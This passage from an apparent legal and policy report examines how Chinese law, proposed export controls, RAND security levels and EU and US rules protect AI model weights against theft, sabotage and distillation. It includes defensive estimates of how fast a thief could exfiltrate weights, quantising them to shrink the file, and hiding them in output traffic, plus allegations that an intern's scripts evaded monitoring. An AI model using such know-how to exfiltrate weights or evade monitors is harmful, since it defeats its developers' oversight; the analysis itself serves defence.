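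Article 285 also makes it a crime merely to enter a computer system in the field of state affairs, national defence or "cutting-edge science and technology". Prosecutors might argue that a leading AI laboratory's cluster falls into the last category. If a court agreed, they would not need to prove that the intruder copied anything.

The Criminal Law contains one offence for careless operators. Article 286-1 applies to a network service provider that neglects its legal security duties and then refuses an official order to correct the problem. If serious consequences follow, the penalty is up to three years' imprisonment. The listed consequences are the mass spread of unlawful content, a harmful leak of users' information, and the loss of evidence in criminal cases. The theft of model weights could count only under the residual category of "other serious circumstances". Because a company can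 avoid the offence by obeying the order, the article helps regulators enforce their instructions but creates no separate duty to protect a model.

Chinese courts have imprisoned engineers over technical secrets in the related chip industry. In July 2025, 14 former employees of HiSilicon, Huawei's chip subsidiary, received sentences of up to six years over Wi-Fi chip technology they had used in a new company.

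### Douyin's model and the general clause

The leading Chinese case on copied weights is a civil suit over a camera filter. On 15 June 2020, Douyin, the Chinese sister app of TikTok, launched an effect that turned users' faces into comic-book characters in real time. Douyin's operator had trained the model behind the effect on artists' drawings paired with photographs of real people. On 4 August, the company Yiruike added a similar effect to its app B612. Douyin's operator sued for copyright infringement and unfair competition and demanded more than 5 million yuan.

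Yiruike said that an outside firm had developed its model independently. The Chaoyang District court in Beijing had experts compare the model with Douyin's. According to the Beijing casebook, the pictures matched closely, including their flaws, and the models' structure, convolutional-layer data (the numbers in the layers that process images), resolution and activation functions also matched closely. Yiruike could not produce records of its own training. The court concluded that Yiruike had used Douyin's structure and parameters, and awarded 1.5 million yuan in damages and 100,000 yuan in costs.

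The Beijing Intellectual Property Court upheld the judgment on 31 March 2025. Article 2 of the Anti-Unfair Competition Law, not copyright, protected the model, as China IP Law Update's *Beijing Intellectual Property Court* (2025) explains. Article 2 is a general clause that requires companies to act in good faith and respect business ethics. The court found that Douyin had gained a competitive advantage by investing in the model and that Yiruike had avoided this investment by taking the result. The revised law keeps the clause and adds a duty to compete fairly, as the law firm Lifang's comparison of the old and new texts shows.

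The Supreme People's Court included the case in its typical cases for 2025, which lower courts use as guidance, so other courts are now much more likely to treat parameters as something a developer can protect. A claim under Article 2 also has an advantage over a trade-secret claim, because the developer does not have to prove that it took confidentiality measures. But that means the ruling gives developers even less incentive to improve their security.

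Its reach is uncertain. According to the casebook, unfair-competition law is no "master key" for new technologies, and courts should not stretch the general clause. In its reading, similarity is lawful if it results from studying public technology, making legitimate improvements or building a model with substantially different functions. The case also involved two competing products already on the market. A thief who hoards stolen weights, or uses them to commit fraud, does not compete with the developer in the same way.

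### Two cases of sabotage

ByteDance, which owns Douyin and TikTok, brought the best-known case about interference with training. In 2024 it dismissed an intern, Tian Keyu, and sued him in the Haidian District court in Beijing. It claimed 8 million yuan for its losses and 20,000 yuan in expenses, according to *ByteDance Seeks Over USD1.1 Million From Ex-Intern* (Xu, 2024). It also sought a public apology.

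ByteDance said that Tian had written and altered code to disrupt research because he was unhappy with how his team shared its resources. It said the damage was confined to research projects in its commercial technology team, and that rumours of 8,000 affected chips and losses of more than $10 million were greatly exaggerated. In a podcast in October 2026, Tian admitted stopping another intern's jobs about five times over roughly ten days, with a program he had asked GPT to write, but denied poisoning any model. Former colleagues then published a report that dates the first interference to March 2024 and the last to 30 July. Huxiu's *双面田柯宇* (2026) describes their claims that his scripts imitated hardware faults and evaded monitoring, but stresses that these are one side's allegations and that Tian had not yet responded.

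The first-instance court treated the case as a breach of contract and ordered Tian to pay 500,000 yuan and forfeit his internship pay, according to DoNews' *字节前实习生田柯宇回应“模型投毒”* (2026). The 500,000 yuan is about 6 percent of what ByteDance had claimed. DoNews also says the conduct did not amount to a crime, but a civil judgment about a contract does not determine that. ByteDance's appeal was still pending in mid-October 2026, according to 凤凰网科技's *被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧* (2026).

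In a second case, an algorithm engineer named Wang, who worked in a company's AI short-drama department, received five years and ten months in prison for damaging a computer information system, the offence in Article 286. He also had to pay his employer about 204,000 yuan. Sina's *北京首例“破坏人工智能模型刑事案件”宣判* (2026), which draws on Red Star News, calls this Beijing's first criminal case over damage to an AI model. The sentence is above five years, so the court must have found especially serious consequences, even though the compensation was less than half of what Tian was told to pay.

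In both cases, someone who already had access interfered with training. Neither case involved a stolen copy, and neither court punished the employer for letting an employee do so much damage. The cases show that sabotage can be a crime whether or not the target is secret, so prosecutors could still rely on Article 286 if an intruder corrupted the training of an open-weight model.

### Distillation

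Distillation is harder to fit into these laws because the person copying the model never holds the original weights. National Law Review criticises the 2025 revision for giving no guidance on distillation.

A trade-secret claim against someone who trained a model on another model's answers would probably be weak. The answers are not secret once the service has sent them to a customer. Trade-secret rules also generally permit people to take apart and analyse a product they obtained from a public source, although it is debatable whether sending questions to an online service counts as analysing a "product". The developer's case would be stronger if the copyist had used stolen accounts or broken into the service, because Article 10 of the rules treats unauthorised access to accounts and servers as improper. A term of service that forbids training on the answers would support a contract claim,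 but it would not make the answers trade secrets.

Unfair competition law looks more promising. Article 13 of the revised law newly prohibits using fraud or evading technical controls to obtain or use data that another company lawfully holds. A distiller that opened thousands of accounts under false names to get round usage limits might violate it, if a court accepted that answers generated on request are data the developer "holds". A developer might also be able to rely on the law's general clause. In an earlier dispute, a Beijing court ordered a company to pay 5 million yuan for copying more than 50,000 short videos and their comments from a rival app. Much as in the Douyin case, the court reasoned that the defendant had benefited from another company's investment without bearing the cost.

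The developer's main difficulty would be proving that the rival distilled its model. Douyin won partly because the two models matched layer by layer. A distilled model has its own weights and may have a different architecture, so comparing layers would prove little. The developer would need account records and traffic logs linking the rival to the queries, or distinctive errors that both models make. The rival would reply that it trained its own model at its own expense and that the resemblance was legitimate.

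Criminal liability is even less likely. Asking a public chatbot questions is not an intrusion, even if a distiller asks millions of them. Article 285 might apply if the distiller bypassed a technical barrier to get the answers.

### The reported national-security offence

In July 2026, Reuters reported that Chinese officials meeting about export limits had also discussed making any leak or theft of proprietary AI technology an offence under national security law. The Straits Times carried the report as *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models*. Three unnamed people described the meetings, but only one mentioned this proposal. The ministry and the companies did not respond to Reuters. The risk-analysis firm RANE identifies the statute as the National Security Law of 2015, but it relies on Reuters and so does not corroborate the claim.

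It is unclear how far officials have taken the idea since July. A ministry rule could not make it an offence, because under the Legislation Law only the National People's Congress and its Standing Committee can define crimes. The National Security Law mostly sets out principles and general duties and has no scale of punishments, so the legislature would probably have to amend the Criminal Law as well, or pass a separate statute.

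Reuters did not say who would be liable. "Theft" suggests the thief, but a "leak" can also be the fault of a company that failed to secure its servers. Article 13 of the National Security Law allows either reading, since it holds liable anyone who endangers national security or fails in a duty to protect it. An offence could be written to cover negligence, as Article 398 of the Criminal Law does by punishing people who disclose state secrets either intentionally or through serious negligence. State-secrets law would already apply to a model that the authorities had classified as a state secret, and the trade-secret rules expressly leave such information to that law.

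Making owners liable for leaks would change the answer to this report's main question more than any of the court cases do. A company that could be prosecuted for a leak would in effect have to guard its weights, whether or not a rule specified how. But it would also have a strong reason to hide a theft, which could delay the police and leave other laboratories exposed to the same attackers.

### An engineer copies the successor

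Suppose an engineer at the example company plugs an external drive into the training cluster and copies the latest 4.4-terabyte checkpoint of the unreleased successor. She has a valid password and needs to read the file for her work. The company graded the cluster at level 2, left the checkpoint unencrypted and had every employee sign a confidentiality agreement.

The checkpoint is very probably a trade secret. It is unpublished and expensive, and the agreement, the password and the access logs are the kinds of measures listed in Article 9. The engineer's lawyer could argue that such a valuable file needed encryption, but that seems unlikely to succeed because the company had told her in writing to keep it confidential. Her permission to read the file does not help her either, because Article 10 covers copying beyond one's authorisation and transferring secrets to a device outside the owner's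 control.

She has therefore infringed the trade secret even before showing it to anyone. The company can ask a court or the market regulator to order her to return the drive, and the regulator can fine her. If a reasonable licence for the model would cost more than 300,000 yuan, as it almost certainly would, she can also be prosecuted under Article 219. If she took it for a foreign buyer, Article 219-1 applies and she faces a longer possible sentence.

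Prosecutors could add a charge under Article 285. In a guiding case from 2017, the Supreme People's Procuratorate treated the use of a valid account beyond its authorised purpose as intrusion. The engineer could object that the case involved an employee who lent his login details to an outsider, whereas she used her own account on a system she was allowed to enter. Article 286 would apply only if she also deleted or altered something, for example by planting a backdoor in the copy that the company kept.

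The outcome might be different if she had found the checkpoint on the forgotten test server from the earlier example. If that server had no password and kept no logs, the company could point only to the agreement as a confidentiality measure, and it might not be able to prove who made the copy. Trade-secret law would not impose a fine on the company for leaving the file there.

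## Export control of weights and source code

Export controls limit how a model's owner may send it abroad, rather than targeting theft. In October 2026 MOFCOM and the Ministry of Science and Technology proposed extending them to the weights and source code of large models. Their draft lists a developer's assets more precisely than any of the AI regulations do, so it is the most likely place to find a specific duty to protect them.

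### How the catalogue works

Chinese companies may export most technology freely and only have to register the contract. The exceptions are listed in the Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export, which two ministries maintain under the Foreign Trade Law and the State Council's regulations on technology trade. Nobody may export a prohibited technology, and exporting a restricted one requires a licence. Xinhua's *China revises catalog of technologies subject to export controls* dates the first catalogue to 2001 and lists revisions in 2008, 2020, 2023 and July 2025, the last of which added a technology for making battery cathodes.

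An exporter needs a letter of intent from the authorities before it negotiates in substance or signs anything, and then needs the licence itself, according to National Law Review's *China’s Proposed Biopharma and AI Technology Export Controls* (2026). The contract takes effect only once the authorities grant the licence.

AI entered the catalogue before large language models became a major business. In 2020 Beijing added algorithms after the first Trump administration threatened to ban TikTok unless its American assets were sold, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). The additions included technology for recommending content to individual users and AI interfaces such as speech recognition. These entries do not name model weights, though a regulator might apply the interface entry to parts of a chatbot.

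China controls dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses, under a separate Export Control Law. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) stresses that the catalogue is not part of that regime. One dual-use control covers part of a training pipeline. From 29 December 2026, exporters will need a licence for data-collection and model-training systems specially designed for legged robots, according to the announcement reproduced in IT之家's *商务部、海关总署对部分腿式机器人相关物项实施出口管制，12 月 29 日起实施* (2026). This control does not apply to a laboratory that trains chatbots.

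### What is in force and what is proposed

Announcement 48, published on MOFCOM's website on 16 October (商务部, 2026), proposes adding 40 technologies to the catalogue, 23 of them in AI and the rest in biomedicine and solar power. It also requires exporters to register exports of those technologies while the proposal is pending.

The additions are not law. The ministries took comments until 15 November and do not appear to have issued a revised catalogue by early December. Until one takes effect, a developer does not need a licence merely because its model meets the draft's criteria. According to the law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal (2026), the draft would prohibit exports under six of the 23 AI entries and restrict them under the other 17.

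Registration has been compulsory since 16 October, including for exports that had begun but were not complete. It applies when:

- the owner transfers the technology to someone abroad
- the owner licenses domestic technology for use abroad
- the owner or actual controller of domestic technology becomes a foreign person or company
- MOFCOM expressly requires registration in some other situation.

The exporter must report its identity, the recipient, the destination, the technology and its use, and the expected price. It must also decide for itself whether its technology is on the list. According to National Law Review, registration is only a filing, so the export can go ahead without MOFCOM's consent. ChinaTalk (2026), a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, found no earlier revision of the catalogue that came with interim registration, and suggests that the ministries want better data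 on exports before they decide what to license.

The announcement sets no penalty for failing to register, so any fine would have to be based on the Foreign Trade Law or a State Council regulation. A developer still has good reason to register because it may soon need a licence from the same ministry.

### Manus and the sale of a whole company

Whoever buys a developer gets its weights, code and staff, even if no servers move. File security cannot prevent this, but the registration rule on changes of control addresses it.

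The start-up Manus moved from China to Singapore before Meta agreed to buy it in December 2025, and Meta later had to unwind the purchase. MOFCOM reviewed the deal before the state planner conducted its security review. The authorities then relied on their investment powers. ChinaTalk argues that the new rule effectively codifies the case, that similar deals would need an export licence in future, and that a company would remain under Chinese jurisdiction even if it moved its seat abroad.

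That goes somewhat further than the text. Such a sale currently requires registration, and would need a licence only if the final catalogue covered the technology and treated the sale as an export. The rule applies only to "domestic" technology, and it is arguable whether that includes work a company moved abroad long before the sale. According to National Law Review, a foreign investor who buys a minority stake without gaining control does not trigger registration by that purchase alone.

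### Which models and which files

The draft entry on large models would restrict exports of their core technology. Jincheng Tongda & Neal list this as weights, key checkpoints, underlying source code, architecture design, training optimisation and inference acceleration (ways of running a finished model faster). A developer could therefore need a licence to send its training code to a foreign partner, even if the weights never left China. The firm's list does not include training data or data cleaning. The draft has separate entries on computing clusters and chip design.

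A model is covered if it meets any one of three tests:

- **Compute.** Its training took at least 10²⁶ operations.
- **Size.** It has at least 2 trillion parameters.
- **Global leading level.** It ranks in the world's top ten in public evaluations at the time of export.

The compute threshold matches the one in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. ChinaTalk cites estimates by the research group Epoch AI that no released Chinese model had reached it by 20 October 2026, and that the largest Chinese training runs had used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. For now, the size test matters more. Four Chinese models exceeded 2 trillion parameters, including Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0, and several other developers had models near or above 1 trillion. The Straits Times reports that Alibaba announced plans in September for models of 5 to 10 trillion parameters.

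The ranking test is the hardest to predict, because the draft names no ranking body and rankings often disagree. The evaluations can come from mainstream testing organisations or large industry platforms, in China or abroad. They can measure overall performance, a specialised ability, worldwide usage, safety, training efficiency or something else. A cheap model of modest ability could be covered just because it is widely used. But an unreleased model that no outsider has evaluated is unlikely to appear in a public ranking, so the test would rarely cover a laboratory's most secret work.

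### The example company's successor model

The successor's training run takes about 1.4 × 10²⁵ operations (6 × 60 billion active parameters × 40 trillion tokens), about one-seventh of the 10²⁶ compute threshold. To reach the threshold with the same design, the company would have to train on nearly 280 trillion tokens. This estimate leaves out later stages such as reinforcement learning, but they would have to use six times as much computation as the main run to bring the total to the threshold.

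The successor does meet the size test, which counts all 2.2 trillion parameters, and the draft would restrict it because one test is enough. It falls below the compute threshold because it uses a mixture-of-experts design, which keeps most parameters idle for any given token. If every parameter were active for every token, training would take about 5.3 × 10²⁶ operations and the model would meet both tests. Chinese laboratories are short of computing power and often choose such designs, so a compute threshold alone would miss many of their strongest models.

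ChinaTalk points out that the size test also has a weakness, because developers choose how many parameters a model has. The company could build the successor with 1.9 trillion parameters, still with 60 billion active. Training it would take just as many operations and its abilities would probably be similar, but it would fall below both numerical thresholds.

A model normally keeps the same number of parameters throughout training, so if the finished model has more than 2 trillion, a checkpoint from the first week does too. But the draft covers only "key" checkpoints, and an early one that can barely form a sentence may not qualify. A checkpoint from just before safety training would be much harder to exclude.

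### Models trained on important or core data

Separate entries in the draft, based on training data, would prohibit the export of large models trained on China's core data and used to provide services, and restrict the export of those trained on important data, the lower of the two protected classes. The Straits Times' summary combines the important-data and size tests, but the law firms treat them as independent, so a small model could be restricted because of its training data alone.

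Jincheng Tongda & Neal point out that an export licence could be required even if the original data stays in China. For example, a company that trained a model there on important data could need a licence to send only the weights to a foreign customer. This requirement would be separate from data law, which applies to sending the data itself abroad.

A model trained on important data escapes this entry in two situations. One is that the important data is lawfully available to the public. The other is that important data makes up no more than 0.1 percent of what the developer used, and that three further conditions are met:

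- the data has not substantially improved the ability to develop core technology in the field concerned
- the developer has taken "necessary security measures"
- the model does not reproduce the important data in its output.

If the share is counted in tokens, 0.1 percent of the successor's training data is 40 billion tokens, or roughly 400,000 books. That is a generous allowance, so more cases may depend on the other conditions. It would be hard for a developer to prove that it meets the condition on output, because it can test only a sample of the prompts that might bring out memorised text.

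The condition on security measures is the closest the draft comes to a security requirement, but a company that does not meet it breaks no rule and just needs a licence to export the model. The wording also leaves unclear whether the measures must protect the weights or only keep the important data from leaking through them. The exclusion would not help the example company, because it applies only to this entry and the successor would still be restricted for its size.

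### What is outside the rules or eased

On the day of the announcement, a MOFCOM spokesperson answered questions about its scope, which IT之家 (2026), a Chinese technology news site, reproduced. The deciding question was whether restricted technology moves from inside China to outside. Together with National Law Review's analysis, the answers give this picture of how the final catalogue would treat a restricted large model:

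| What the developer does | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|
| Lets users abroad query the model through a programmable interface, app or website | Outside the rules |
| Puts a lightweight version on users' own devices | Outside the rules, but "lightweight" is undefined |
| Shares technology that is already public | Outside the rules |
| Publishes the weights for the first time | Automatic licence |
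| Runs the model on its own cloud abroad | Export, but an automatic licence may be available |
| Installs the model on a foreign customer's servers | Export that needs an ordinary licence |

None of the easier routes would be open to a model in the prohibited class, such as one trained on core data.

Interface access is exempt because users receive answers while the weights stay on the developer's servers. Because of this exemption, export control would not stop a foreign rival from distilling a model through the interface.

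Technology that is already public falls outside the rules, but National Law Review notes that a first open release would need the automatic licence because the technology is not yet public at that point. The ministry's spokesperson said that such exports could go ahead almost as soon as the developer reported them. The procedure and criteria have yet to be issued. According to ChinaTalk, developers have an incentive to publish large models quickly, before the final catalogue takes effect.

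Registration may already apply to a first release. An open licence lets people abroad use the model, which fits the wording about licensing domestic technology for use abroad. MOFCOM's form also includes a question about exports made without a contract, which ChinaTalk suggests may refer to open releases and code shared within a corporate group. Akin considers it unsettled which activities need registration.

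The announcement excludes technology that entered the public domain through open-source release, academic papers and similar means. It leaves unclear whether this exclusion covers stolen weights that somebody posts online. If it does, the leak would end the export control over the model. Otherwise, the owner would still need a licence to send the weights abroad, even though anyone there could download them.

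### Safety, competition or both

The ministry presents the controls mainly as a safety measure. Its spokesperson said some of the listed technology, such as AI that writes and mutates malicious code, could help attackers strike critical infrastructure, defence and government systems. The spokesperson added that terrorists or other non-state groups might obtain it, and that the state had to keep AI under human control. The spokesperson also described the revision as routine, said it targeted no country, and expected most AI technology to remain free to export.

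Outside observers also see a commercial motive. "This is more than routine maintenance," Ryan Etzcorn of the consultancy Ankura China Advisors told The Straits Times, noting that the draft focuses on industries in which China has a growing edge. ChinaTalk describes the catalogue as a list of technologies that give China leverage over other countries, and says the controls on frontier models primarily protect intellectual property. It adds that Xi Jinping does not separate this aim from national security, and that he linked the two in a 2020 speech.

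The criteria for large models fit the commercial reading better. Usage and training efficiency measure success in the market, and a model can rank in the top ten on either without being dangerous. The entries on malicious code and on agents for sensitive government systems fit the safety reading. The lenient treatment of open releases fits neither reading well, because publication gives the weights to competitors and criminals alike. This treatment makes more sense if Beijing values the worldwide spread of Chinese models and mainly wants advance notice, and perhaps a chance to object, when a developer hands over something unusually capable.

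### Does export control require a developer to guard its model?

Under the four-part test, the draft covers the right assets and is the most explicit Chinese text on them. However, it binds exporters, who must register now and obtain a licence later. Neither the announcement nor the spokesperson's answers require encryption, access control, monitoring or any other defence against intruders. A developer that never sends its model abroad has nothing to register and could leave the weights on an open server without breaching the export rules.

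It is very unlikely that an authority could treat an owner as an unlicensed exporter for carelessly letting a foreign hacker steal its technology. Such a theft does move technology from inside China to outside, which is what the spokesperson's question asked about. But the State Council's regulations define a technology export as a transfer through trade, investment or economic and technical cooperation, and a break-in is none of these. The owner also cannot register an export in advance if it doesn't know about it.

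If the engineer who copied the successor sold it to a company abroad, that would be trade, and once the catalogue was final she could be liable for exporting restricted technology without a licence as well as for stealing a trade secret. If a developer's own staff sent a checkpoint to a foreign office for convenience, the company would be responsible, because restricted technology would have left the country even though nobody had stolen it. To avoid this, the company would have to know where its controlled files are and stop employees from sending them abroad without clearance. These controls would also catch some thefts, although the company would have adopted them to comply with export rules.

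Licence conditions are a more promising way to introduce safeguards. MOFCOM could, for example, approve an installation on a foreign customer's servers only if the weights stayed encrypted and only a short list of people had access. The spokesperson's wording on overseas clouds may imply a similar condition, since it reserves automatic licences for situations of relatively controllable risk, "such as" the developer's own cloud. If owning the cloud is enough, this adds no security requirement. If the developer must also show that the risk is controllable, officials could ask how it protects the weights. MOFCOM has not said which reading applies, and any demanding condition would need a basis in a higher-ranking legal text. Even then, the condition would protect only the copy abroad, not the original on the training cluster.

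The final catalogue could have a larger effect through data law. Under the national standard on classifying data, a link to export-controlled items can make data "important data". At present, a developer can argue that its model is not controlled. Once the catalogue restricted models above 2 trillion parameters, the example company could no longer argue this for the successor, and the authorities would have a much stronger case for classing its weights as important data. With that classification, the weights would be subject to stricter duties, including the annual report, even if the company never exported the model.

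## Comparing Chinese duties with a weight-security benchmark and with foreign rules

China's network and data laws require developers to use encryption, access control and similar measures, but rarely specify how strong these must be. A benchmark designed for model weights shows how much protection a company would have if it did only what Chinese law requires. Comparing Chinese law with foreign rules shows whether its gaps are unusual.

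### RAND's five security levels

The best-known benchmark comes from RAND's 2024 study of weight theft. RAND interviewed 32 experts, 14 of whom worked at frontier AI companies, and sorted attackers into five groups by skill and resources. It rated how feasible each of 38 methods of theft would be for each group, on a scale of 1 to 5. It then generally placed each defence in the lowest security level whose attackers had a realistic chance of using the method that the defence blocks. The chance of success can differ greatly between groups. In its announcement of the study, RAND (2024) put an amateur's chance of finding and exploiting an existing flaw in a developer's machine-learning software below 20 percent, and the most capable states' chance above 80 percent.

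| Level | Attackers that a system at this level can probably stop | Examples of measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted mass attacks | Access control, logs, multi-factor login |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights kept only on servers, encryption in transit, monitoring of copies, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Central storage on dedicated machines, restricted interfaces, approval by several people, an insider threat programme |
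| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hackers | Isolated storage, hardware limits on output, protection of weights while in use |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Advanced network isolation, and measures that were not yet feasible in 2024 |

Each level includes the measures of the levels below it. SL2 does not cover insiders, although RAND considers them one of the biggest risks to a company at that level. The lowest level meant to stop the engineer who copied the successor model onto an external drive is therefore SL3.

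RAND applied its benchmark to five places where a developer has to protect a model: the training cluster, the research environment, internal use, the public interface, and customers' own servers. China's generative AI measures, by contrast, apply only once a company serves the public.

In the benchmark's analysis of state attackers, RAND mostly assumes that a foreign government is trying to steal the weights in secret. But it warns that companies will find it much harder to secure their weights in countries whose intelligence services have used state power for cyber or physical operations at home. This matters to Chinese developers because an authority that can legally enter a data centre does not have to defeat its access controls.

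Work on SL5, the top level, has advanced since 2024. RAND argued in August 2026 that developers could already use proven technology to build SL5 data centres for running finished models. This technology includes data diodes, which let data travel in only one direction. The draft SL5 standard by Thiergart and colleagues is meant to keep such security compatible with productive development. Few companies are near SL5, so SL3 is the more useful benchmark for a legal minimum.

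### SL3 as a list of 262 controls

The 2024 benchmark describes many measures in short phrases, such as "insider threat program", which two companies could carry out very differently. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) turns SL3 into 262 standardised controls. RAND adapted them from Special Publication 800-53, a catalogue of more than 1,000 security controls and enhancements that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) maintains for American federal computer systems. Many security teams already know this catalogue, and NIST publishes procedures for assessing its controls, so a company could reuse much of its existing paperwork.

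The controls address 31 methods of attack that RAND rates as highly feasible. In 2024, RAND listed 38 methods and considered eight of them probably infeasible for anyone below the level of state hackers. That leaves 30, so the new list probably covers much the same methods. RAND assumes the attackers are organised criminals and insiders. It designed the controls so that a company could introduce them step by step within six to 12 months. A developer that began introducing them when it started training a model might still be doing so when the model was ready to launch.

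SL3 is not meant to stop a capable state that makes a serious effort. Gupta, in *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers*, cites a Financial Times report that security reviews placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or below SL3. The assessment came from two people familiar with the matter, and Reuters could not verify it, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*. If the assessment is right, a Chinese law requiring SL3 would demand more than some leading American developers now do.

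SL3 also protects poorly against distillation, because the 2024 benchmark limits queries per login at that level but a distiller can open thousands of accounts. RAND published a separate benchmark for training methods, with five levels and 44 attack methods, and found that its lower levels closely match what good companies in the industry already do.

RAND said in 2024 that its benchmarks were guidelines and should not be used as requirements or as part of a compliance regime. Falling short of SL3 therefore does not by itself put a developer in breach of any rule, in China or elsewhere.

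### Ten controls and the Chinese texts

The table below compares ten measures with Chinese rules. It gives the level at which each measure, or an early form of it, first appears in RAND's 2024 benchmark. The gradings are this report's reading of the texts and have no official standing. "The Scheme" is the Multi-Level Protection Scheme. Its controls count here as a general duty because the Cybersecurity Law requires operators to follow the Scheme.

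| Control | RAND level | Chinese rules | Text and main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory of copies | SL2 | General duty | The Scheme, level 2 upwards: a list of assets, which need not show each copy of the weights |
| Limits on who can read the weights | SL1, stricter at SL3 | General duty | Network data regulations, Article 9; the Scheme, with file-level permissions at level 3. No limit on numbers |
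| Two-person approval | SL3 | Nothing | The Scheme's approval rule for code at level 3 covers changes and releases, not copying |
| Outbound transfer limits | SL4 | Nothing | The Scheme controls where traffic leaves, not how much |
| Encryption during use | SL4 | Nothing | Existing duties cover storage and transit |
| Hardware security | SL1, stricter at SL3 | General duty | The Scheme: controlled machine rooms. Hardware-based checks of start-up software are optional at level 3 |
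| Insider screening | SL3 | General duty | The Scheme: background checks. Stricter vetting only for critical infrastructure and some important data |
| Supply-chain checks | SL1, stricter at SL2 and SL3 | General duty | The Scheme: security terms in supplier contracts. GB/T 45654-2025 adds guidance on auditing components |
| Independent attack testing | SL2 | General duty | The Scheme: a yearly outside assessment at level 3, mainly of whether controls work as required |
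| Incident reporting | SL2 | General duty | Cybersecurity Law, Article 27; network data regulations, Article 11. A theft of weights alone may fall below the thresholds |

No row contains a specific duty. Seven contain a general duty, and three contain nothing, not even guidance.

Most companies rarely need the three missing controls. A general security standard has to suit hospitals, shops and ministries, whose staff constantly read and copy many small records. Almost nobody needs to copy model weights, so RAND's benchmark can restrict access to them more tightly. At SL3, authorised staff reach the weights only through software that lets them run or study the model but makes the file hard to extract. The Scheme instead uses permissions to control who may read a file, and anyone who can read a file can normally copy it.

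Two of the three controls appear only at SL4, so a company could meet most of the 2024 SL3 benchmark without them. The levels are an imperfect guide to priority, though. RAND listed confidential computing (hardware that protects data while a chip processes it) among the measures developers should adopt first, and said in 2024 that companies could introduce it within a year. Anthropic listed two-party authorisation and limits on outbound bandwidth among its measures against non-state attackers, roughly the group that SL3 addresses.

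Some of the seven general duties look stronger in the table than they would be for the example company's training cluster, because several of the controls apply only at level 3 and the company could grade the cluster at level 2.

The inventory row also leaves out easily forgotten copies, since an asset list can record a storage server without mentioning the old checkpoints on it. American guidance can have a similar gap. One control in RAND's catalogue for AI developers calls for a central inventory of production models, which might leave out an abandoned checkpoint or a model still in training. RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle* adds version monitoring, encryption and role-based access. The 2024 benchmark is broader on this point, because SL2 includes controlling and monitoring copies of weights across a company's whole network.

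The methods differ most in testing. An assessor under the Scheme checks the system against a list of requirements. At SL3, RAND calls for continuous attempts to break in, including by an elite outside team with substantial funding and access to the system's design and code. The team must also try attacks that an employee could carry out, and focus particularly on the weights. A company might pass the yearly assessment and still learn from such a team that one researcher's account can download every checkpoint.

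### What a transfer limit does to a theft

A limit on outbound traffic is the easiest of these controls to express in numbers. Without one, a thief could copy the successor's 4.4 terabytes (35.2 trillion bits) out of the company in about 9.8 hours at one gigabit per second.

Suppose the company instead limits all outbound traffic from the training cluster to 50 gigabytes a day. The same copy then takes 88 days (4,400 ÷ 50), even if the thief uses the entire allowance. The cap averages about 4.6 megabits per second, less than half a percent of what the connection can carry. The company has almost three months to notice that outbound traffic is reaching the cap every day. Investigators could also trace the whole transfer in the six months of logs that the Cybersecurity Law requires, if those logs record outbound traffic.

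A thief can shorten the transfer by storing each parameter in four bits instead of 16, which shrinks the file to 1.1 terabytes but reduces the model's quality somewhat. The transfer then takes about 2.4 hours at full speed and 22 days under the cap.

The cap does not protect the training code, which is only a few megabytes, or stop an employee with an external drive. It also interferes with launching the successor, because the company has to move all 4.4 terabytes to the inference servers. The company therefore needs a separate channel that the cap does not cover. Requiring two people to approve each use of that channel would keep a dishonest employee acting alone from using it to steal the model.

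The public servers need a different limit because they have to send data out. If each of the chatbot's 20 million users received 2,000 tokens a day, the replies would total about 160 gigabytes a day. With a daily cap of 200 gigabytes, a thief who hid the weights in the remaining 40 gigabytes would need 110 days. A cap can slow theft this much because text is tiny compared with weights. A service that produced video would send out far more data, so a thief could hide a transfer much more easily.

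### The European Union's duty

Four foreign rules come close to a legal duty to protect weights. One of them no longer applies.

| Rule | Who must comply | What it requires | Who checks | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ training operations | "Adequate" cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure | European Commission, through its AI Office | €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
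| California's SB 53 | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations, with annual revenue above $500 million | A published framework that covers the security of unreleased weights, and compliance with it | State Attorney General; the Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Much the same developers | Much the same framework, and incident reports within 72 hours | An office in the Department of Financial Services, and the Attorney General | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
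| US Executive Order 14110, October 2023 to January 2025 | Companies developing models above 10²⁶ operations | Reports to the government on who held the weights and how the company protected them | Department of Commerce | None in the order itself; up to $10,000 or a year in prison under the underlying statute |

The European rule is the only one now in force that directly requires a model to be protected. activeMind.legal's *Article 55* reproduces the requirement that providers "ensure an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. The rule applies only to models with systemic risk. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* includes the definition of systemic risk as a risk specific to the most capable models that could significantly affect the EU market or the public.

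Article 55 does not mention weights, but the Act's recitals, the introductory paragraphs that explain its aims, do. Recital 115 addresses model theft and suggests securing weights, algorithms, servers and datasets. The European Commission's *Recital 114* makes clear that providers must protect the model whether they offer it by itself or as part of a product. Recitals create no duties of their own, but courts use them to interpret the articles, so a provider would struggle to argue that "the model" excludes its weights. By the four-part test, Article 55 is a specific duty except in its exact wording. It covers the relevant asset and penalizes poor security even without a theft.

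But "adequate" is no more exact than the "necessary measures" in Chinese texts. The EU deals with this through a code of practice, which providers may use to show compliance until a harmonised European standard is available. The code is optional, and providers can show compliance in other ways, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The duties took effect in August 2025 and the Commission gained its enforcement powers a year later, so there has been little time for decisions on what counts as adequate.

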